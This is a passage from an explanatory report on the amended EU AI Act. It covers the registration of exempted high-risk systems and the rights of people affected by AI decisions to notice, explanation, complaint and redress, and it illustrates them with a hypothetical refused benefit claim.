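The provider still enters its contact details, the product's trade name, intended purpose and status, and the condition in Article 6(3) that it relies on. (Article 49 still refers to point 9 in its rules for the non-public section, apparently because nobody corrected the cross-reference.)

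Parliament and Council called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of the EU's amending regulation, but wanted it simpler and more proportionate. They thought the shorter entry would not undermine protection, because the provider must still document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities should be able to request it. The coalition agreed in June that the negotiators had avoided the worst outcome, but argued that the shorter entries would make it hard to follow a product across countries, and harder for researchers and affected people to check whether companies had classified their systems correctly.

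The coalition slightly overstates the first deletion when it describes the reasons for the exemption as gone, because a provider must still name the condition it relies on. A researcher who finds a tool for ranking job applicants registered as "preparatory work" has enough information to complain, even though only an authority can demand the explanation. Losing the list of countries is worse, because a supervisor in Portugal can no longer tell from the database which exempt products are on sale there. The February letter's comparison between countries would now have to rely on providers' addresses, which are a poor guide to where they sell. The saving must also be tiny. If the whole entry takes two and a half hours, these two fields take a fraction of that, and the provider has to write down its reasons anyway.

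### When registration starts

Formally, Article 49 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended Article 113 did not postpone it. But it is hard to see what a provider would have to register before the classification rules, including those on exemptions, start to apply in December 2027.

The mismatch has caused some confusion. In late July, Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, on the news site Euractiv, that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. He added that companies might still have to register by 2 August 2026, because the legislators had not postponed Article 49, which contains the duty. It makes more sense to read the two dates together, but the legislators could have removed the doubt by postponing Article 49 as well.

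The database will also fill slowly once it opens, and many existing CV tools may never appear in it, because the transitional rules for older systems apply to registration too.

A trial version of the database is currently online. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* presents it as the official database and as "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". Even when full, it could not be comprehensive, because private deployers have no obligation to register, as the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the same site confirms. The site is labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept, and the entries look like test data. The Commission's *Deployments* page lists 22 uses, the latest dated 17 August 2026. According to this list, The Hague's police, the city of Vienna and a "Stockholm Border Control Agency" all use a product called VisionAI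 3000 for education and vocational training. The Commission's *High-risk AI systems* list contains 23 products, including one from a provider named "High Risk Test CY".

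## Explanation, complaint and redress for affected people

The 2021 proposal imposed duties on providers and users and gave powers to authorities, but it gave no rights to people affected by AI systems. In their joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities called this a "blind spot" and urged the legislators to add rights and remedies.

Access Now agreed in August 2021, and backed a proposal by the legal scholar Melanie Fink. EU law already requires public authorities to give reasons for many of their decisions. Fink wanted the AI Act to state that this right to a reasoned decision applies when an authority uses AI, and to clarify how to judge whether the authority has respected it. The proposal would have helped the benefit claimant and the traveller more than the job applicant or the borrower, because private companies do not generally owe people a reasoned decision. Access Now also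 asked for an individual complaints mechanism like the GDPR's.

By July 2023 the coalition had a longer list of demands, which also covered private deployers. The trilogue statement, reproduced in AlgorithmWatch's *Final EU negotiations*, includes notice to affected people and a right to seek information about AI-assisted decisions. The coalition also wanted people to be able to complain to a national authority, have someone represent them, and obtain an effective remedy, which in EU law includes access to a court. It wanted public-interest organisations to be able to complain in their own name, which would let them challenge a migration system, for example, without first finding a migrant willing to sign the complaint.

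### Parliament's articles and the final text

Parliament had adopted much of this in June 2023, mostly in Articles 68a to 68d of its negotiating text.

| | Parliament's text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Use of the system, its purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation | Use of the system; the rest is only in a recital |
| Systems covered by the right to explanation | All high-risk systems | Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure |
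| Content of the explanation | The system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Who may complain | People, alone or in groups, about a system relating to them | Any person or organisation |
| Reply to the complainant | Progress and outcome | None required |
| Court action against the authority | Against its binding decisions, or if it does not handle the complaint or report on it within three months | No such article |
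| Collective action | For consumers | For consumers |

The right to complain became wider in one respect, since an organisation can now complain without a victim. But the negotiators removed the duty to report back and the right to take the authority to court. The European Commission's *Recital 170* offers some justification, stating that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. This is partly true, because a claimant can appeal against a refused benefit and a job applicant can sue for discrimination. But those remedies are against the organisation that made the decision, while Parliament's article dealt with a supervisor that ignores a complaint.

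### Notice

Paragraph 11 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to tell people if it uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. The duty applies whatever the outcome, so an employer must notify successful applicants as well as rejected ones.

The paragraph does not say when or how to give the notice. A sentence in an application form might be enough. Recital 93, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. A recital does not bind deployers by itself, so some will probably not mention the right to an explanation, and people who do not know about it will not use it.

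When a system is used for law enforcement, the EU's directive on police data governs the notice instead. It lets member states delay, restrict or omit information, for instance to protect an investigation.

Employers must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, includes recruitment tools among these systems. On that reading, a works council would hear about a CV-ranking tool before any applicant did, and could object while there was still time to change it.

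### Explanation

A person who has received an unfavourable decision can then turn to the European Commission's *Article 86*. She has a right to an explanation from the deployer if:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree;
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

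The last condition depends on her own view, so a welfare office cannot deny her an explanation because it thinks the refusal was fair. It must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law may restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, but recital 171, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describes decisions based "mainly" on it. An office whose caseworkers also read the claimant's documents could argue that the score was only a minor factor, so Article 86 does not apply. The article should prevail, because a recital cannot narrow the provision it explains. But even the consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, uses the word "mainly" when summarising it, so deployers will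 surely try the argument.

It is also unclear how much a deployer has to explain. Software can often calculate how far each piece of data raised or lowered a score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale's 2017 objection that even an accurate breakdown is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest or correct anything. A bank could truthfully tell a borrower that her postcode lowered her score by 12 points, and she still would not know whether the bank was allowed to use it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also finds the usual methods of generating explanations inadequate for credit scoring, and argues for a broad reading of "explanation".

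BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) goes further, arguing that the explanation should let people recognise breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain about them. This would make the right much more useful, but it is hard to read into a provision that mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer could meet both requirements without revealing that nobody had tested the system for bias.

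BEUC's practical proposals are easier to defend. It wants guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and would have to give reasons for any refusal within a short, fixed time. Article 86 sets no deadline. Delay could also destroy evidence, because deployers need only keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, which must be at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs has already commissioned two practical guides, the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) and the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025). The business manual has a section on how to answer a request.

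A private deployer that fails to give notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the amended Act reproduced by Osborne Clarke. Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry this fine, so each member state decides what happens to a deployer that refuses to explain.

### The GDPR's right to an explanation

People already had a similar right under the GDPR. If an organisation makes a significant decision about a person solely by automated means, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. For years scholars disputed whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many also doubted such a right would achieve much, because the GDPR's rules do not cover many types of automated decision.

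The EU Court of Justice settled the first dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. The credit agency cited trade secrets and would not explain the result properly. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. An agency that claims a trade secret must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

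BEUC argues that the same standard should govern Article 86. It probably will, at least in part, since both rights exist to let people challenge decisions. But BEUC overstates how closely the wording matches. The GDPR right covers the logic of the automated processing, while Article 86 covers the system's role in a procedure that may include people, so a court could accept less detail about how the software works.

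Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR does, because it still applies when a human makes the final choice. The GDPR gives people stronger rights when it applies. The organisation normally has to answer within a month, and in most cases the person can demand that a human review the decision and can contest it.

The boundary between the two laws depends on how closely people follow the score in practice. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a welfare office whose caseworkers nearly always follow the score might owe an explanation under the GDPR, even though a human signs every letter. BEUC says Article 86 does not apply at all where the GDPR's right does, but the article's wording, "only to the extent", leaves room for it to fill gaps. A claimant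 cannot know in advance how closely the caseworker followed the score, so she would do well to cite both laws in the same letter.

### Complaint

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the AI Act. The complainant does not have to be a victim, and the article contains no exceptions. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures.

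The text does not mention any duty on the authority to decide the complaint or even reply, though the legislators clearly knew how to write such a duty. When the European Data Protection Supervisor considers fining an EU institution under the Act, it has to involve complainants closely in the proceedings. The official text of the AI Omnibus gives the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on that authority's request. The AI Office may also act on an individual's complaint under Article 85, but it does not have to answer the individual. Under the GDPR, an authority must tell a complainant the outcome, and she can go to court if she hears nothing for three months.

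So Article 85 does not seem to oblige the authority to do either. National administrative law may require a reply, and an authority that discarded every complaint unread would breach even the existing text. A good complaint can also force an investigation indirectly, because Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system endangers fundamental rights, and to order corrections if the system breaks the rules. Article 80 works similarly for systems whose providers have wrongly exempted them. Neither article lets the authority reverse the decision about the person who complained.

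### Collective action

Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that the EU's Representative Actions Directive covers. Under that directive, approved bodies such as consumer organisations can go to court for a group of consumers to stop an infringement or obtain redress, including compensation. BEUC called for this addition in 2022.

The defendant must be a trader, and the infringement must harm the collective interests of consumers. Borrowers refused by a bank fit this description. Benefit claimants and travellers almost certainly do not, because a public authority deciding their cases is not trading with them. A person looking for a job is not normally acting as a consumer.

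### Documents for equality bodies

The AI Act gives individual complainants no right to see the provider's technical file. Article 77 instead gives access to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, when they need the documents for their work. In 2021 Access Now asked for the corresponding article in the proposal to cover users' impact assessments. The final article should cover the FRIA, because it applies to any documentation the Act requires. If the documents are not enough to establish whether fundamental rights law has been broken, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

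The 2024 text let these bodies request documents but required them to inform the market surveillance authority when they did so. Under the AI Omnibus, they send the request to that authority, which must grant access without undue delay, first obtaining the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. According to Recital 36 of the amending regulation, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

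A small equality body no longer has to pursue a software firm in another country by itself. The amended article also covers information as well as documents, and no longer refers only to high-risk Annex III systems. But the equality body now depends on an authority that has no fixed deadline and may be short of staff or reluctant to press a ministry. Only an equality body with strong powers under national law can bypass that authority. Confidentiality rules also apply to whatever an equality body receives, so it may not be able to share the documents with the person it is trying to help.

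### Compensation

The AI Act contains no right to damages. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make damages easier to claim. Someone who sues over harm caused by AI usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, but the defendant holds much of the evidence. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume the link between the defendant's fault and what the system did.

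The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Nobody lost an existing right, but claimants did not get the help with evidence that it offered, and outcomes will vary with national law. Discrimination cases are less affected, since EU law already shifts the burden of proof once the facts suggest discrimination. The GDPR also provides compensation, for distress as well as financial loss, if claimants prove that a breach of it harmed them. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, but they cover harm such as injury and damaged property, so they will not help someone who has lost only a benefit or a job offer.

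### A refused benefit claim

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit in 2028, and her town's welfare office uses scoring software that first went on sale earlier that year. The software gives her claim a high risk score. A caseworker looks at the file and refuses the claim.

1. The office should have told her about the system, perhaps on the application form. If it did not, she may find its entry in the EU database.
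2. She asks for an explanation. The office replies that the software marked her claim for closer checks, and that the caseworker took regular payments into her account for undeclared wages. They were in fact her sister repaying a loan. Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to the data behind the score, but she can request her own personal data under the GDPR.
3. She appeals against the refusal under national social security law. Only this step can restore her benefit. The AI Act does not extend the time limit for appeals, so she should not wait for the explanation before filing.
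4. If she suspects that the software treats people like her unfairly, she complains to the market surveillance authority and cites the published summary of the office's FRIA. The authority may order changes to the system, but it may never write back to her.
5. She also contacts the national equality body, which can request the full FRIA and the provider's documentation. Depending on national law, it may support her in a discrimination case.

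This is a lot to ask of someone who may be behind with her rent. If she gets the money back, it is through an appeal that existed before the AI Act. Because of the Act, she learns about the software and has a better idea of what to put in the appeal.

The other three cases differ as follows:

- The job applicant usually has no administrative appeal, so the employer's explanation may be her first evidence for a discrimination claim.
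- The borrower can often rely on the GDPR or on EU consumer credit law, which has its own right to an explanation of automated credit assessments, and a consumer organisation may be able to sue for her.
- The traveller may receive no notice if the border authority's use counts as law enforcement, and EU or national law may restrict her right to an explanation.

### When the rights apply

Articles 77, 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended Article 113, because the AI Omnibus did not postpone them. Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026. Deployers' postponed duties include notifying people, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date of that duty for Annex III systems.

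People can therefore use Article 85 to complain about breaches of rules already in force, such as the bans on certain practices, but not yet about a welfare office's failure to notify them.

It is harder to say whether people can use Article 86 yet. A claimant refused today could point out that the article applies, that it refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list exists. But the rules that make the listed systems high-risk do not apply yet, and the transitional exemption for older systems is a further obstacle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also concludes that the right's practical reach depends on the timetable for the high-risk rules.

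The claimant in the example had a right to an explanation in 2028 because her town had bought new software. If the office had still been using an unchanged product from 2026, she would have had to rely on the GDPR and show that the caseworker had done little more than follow the score.
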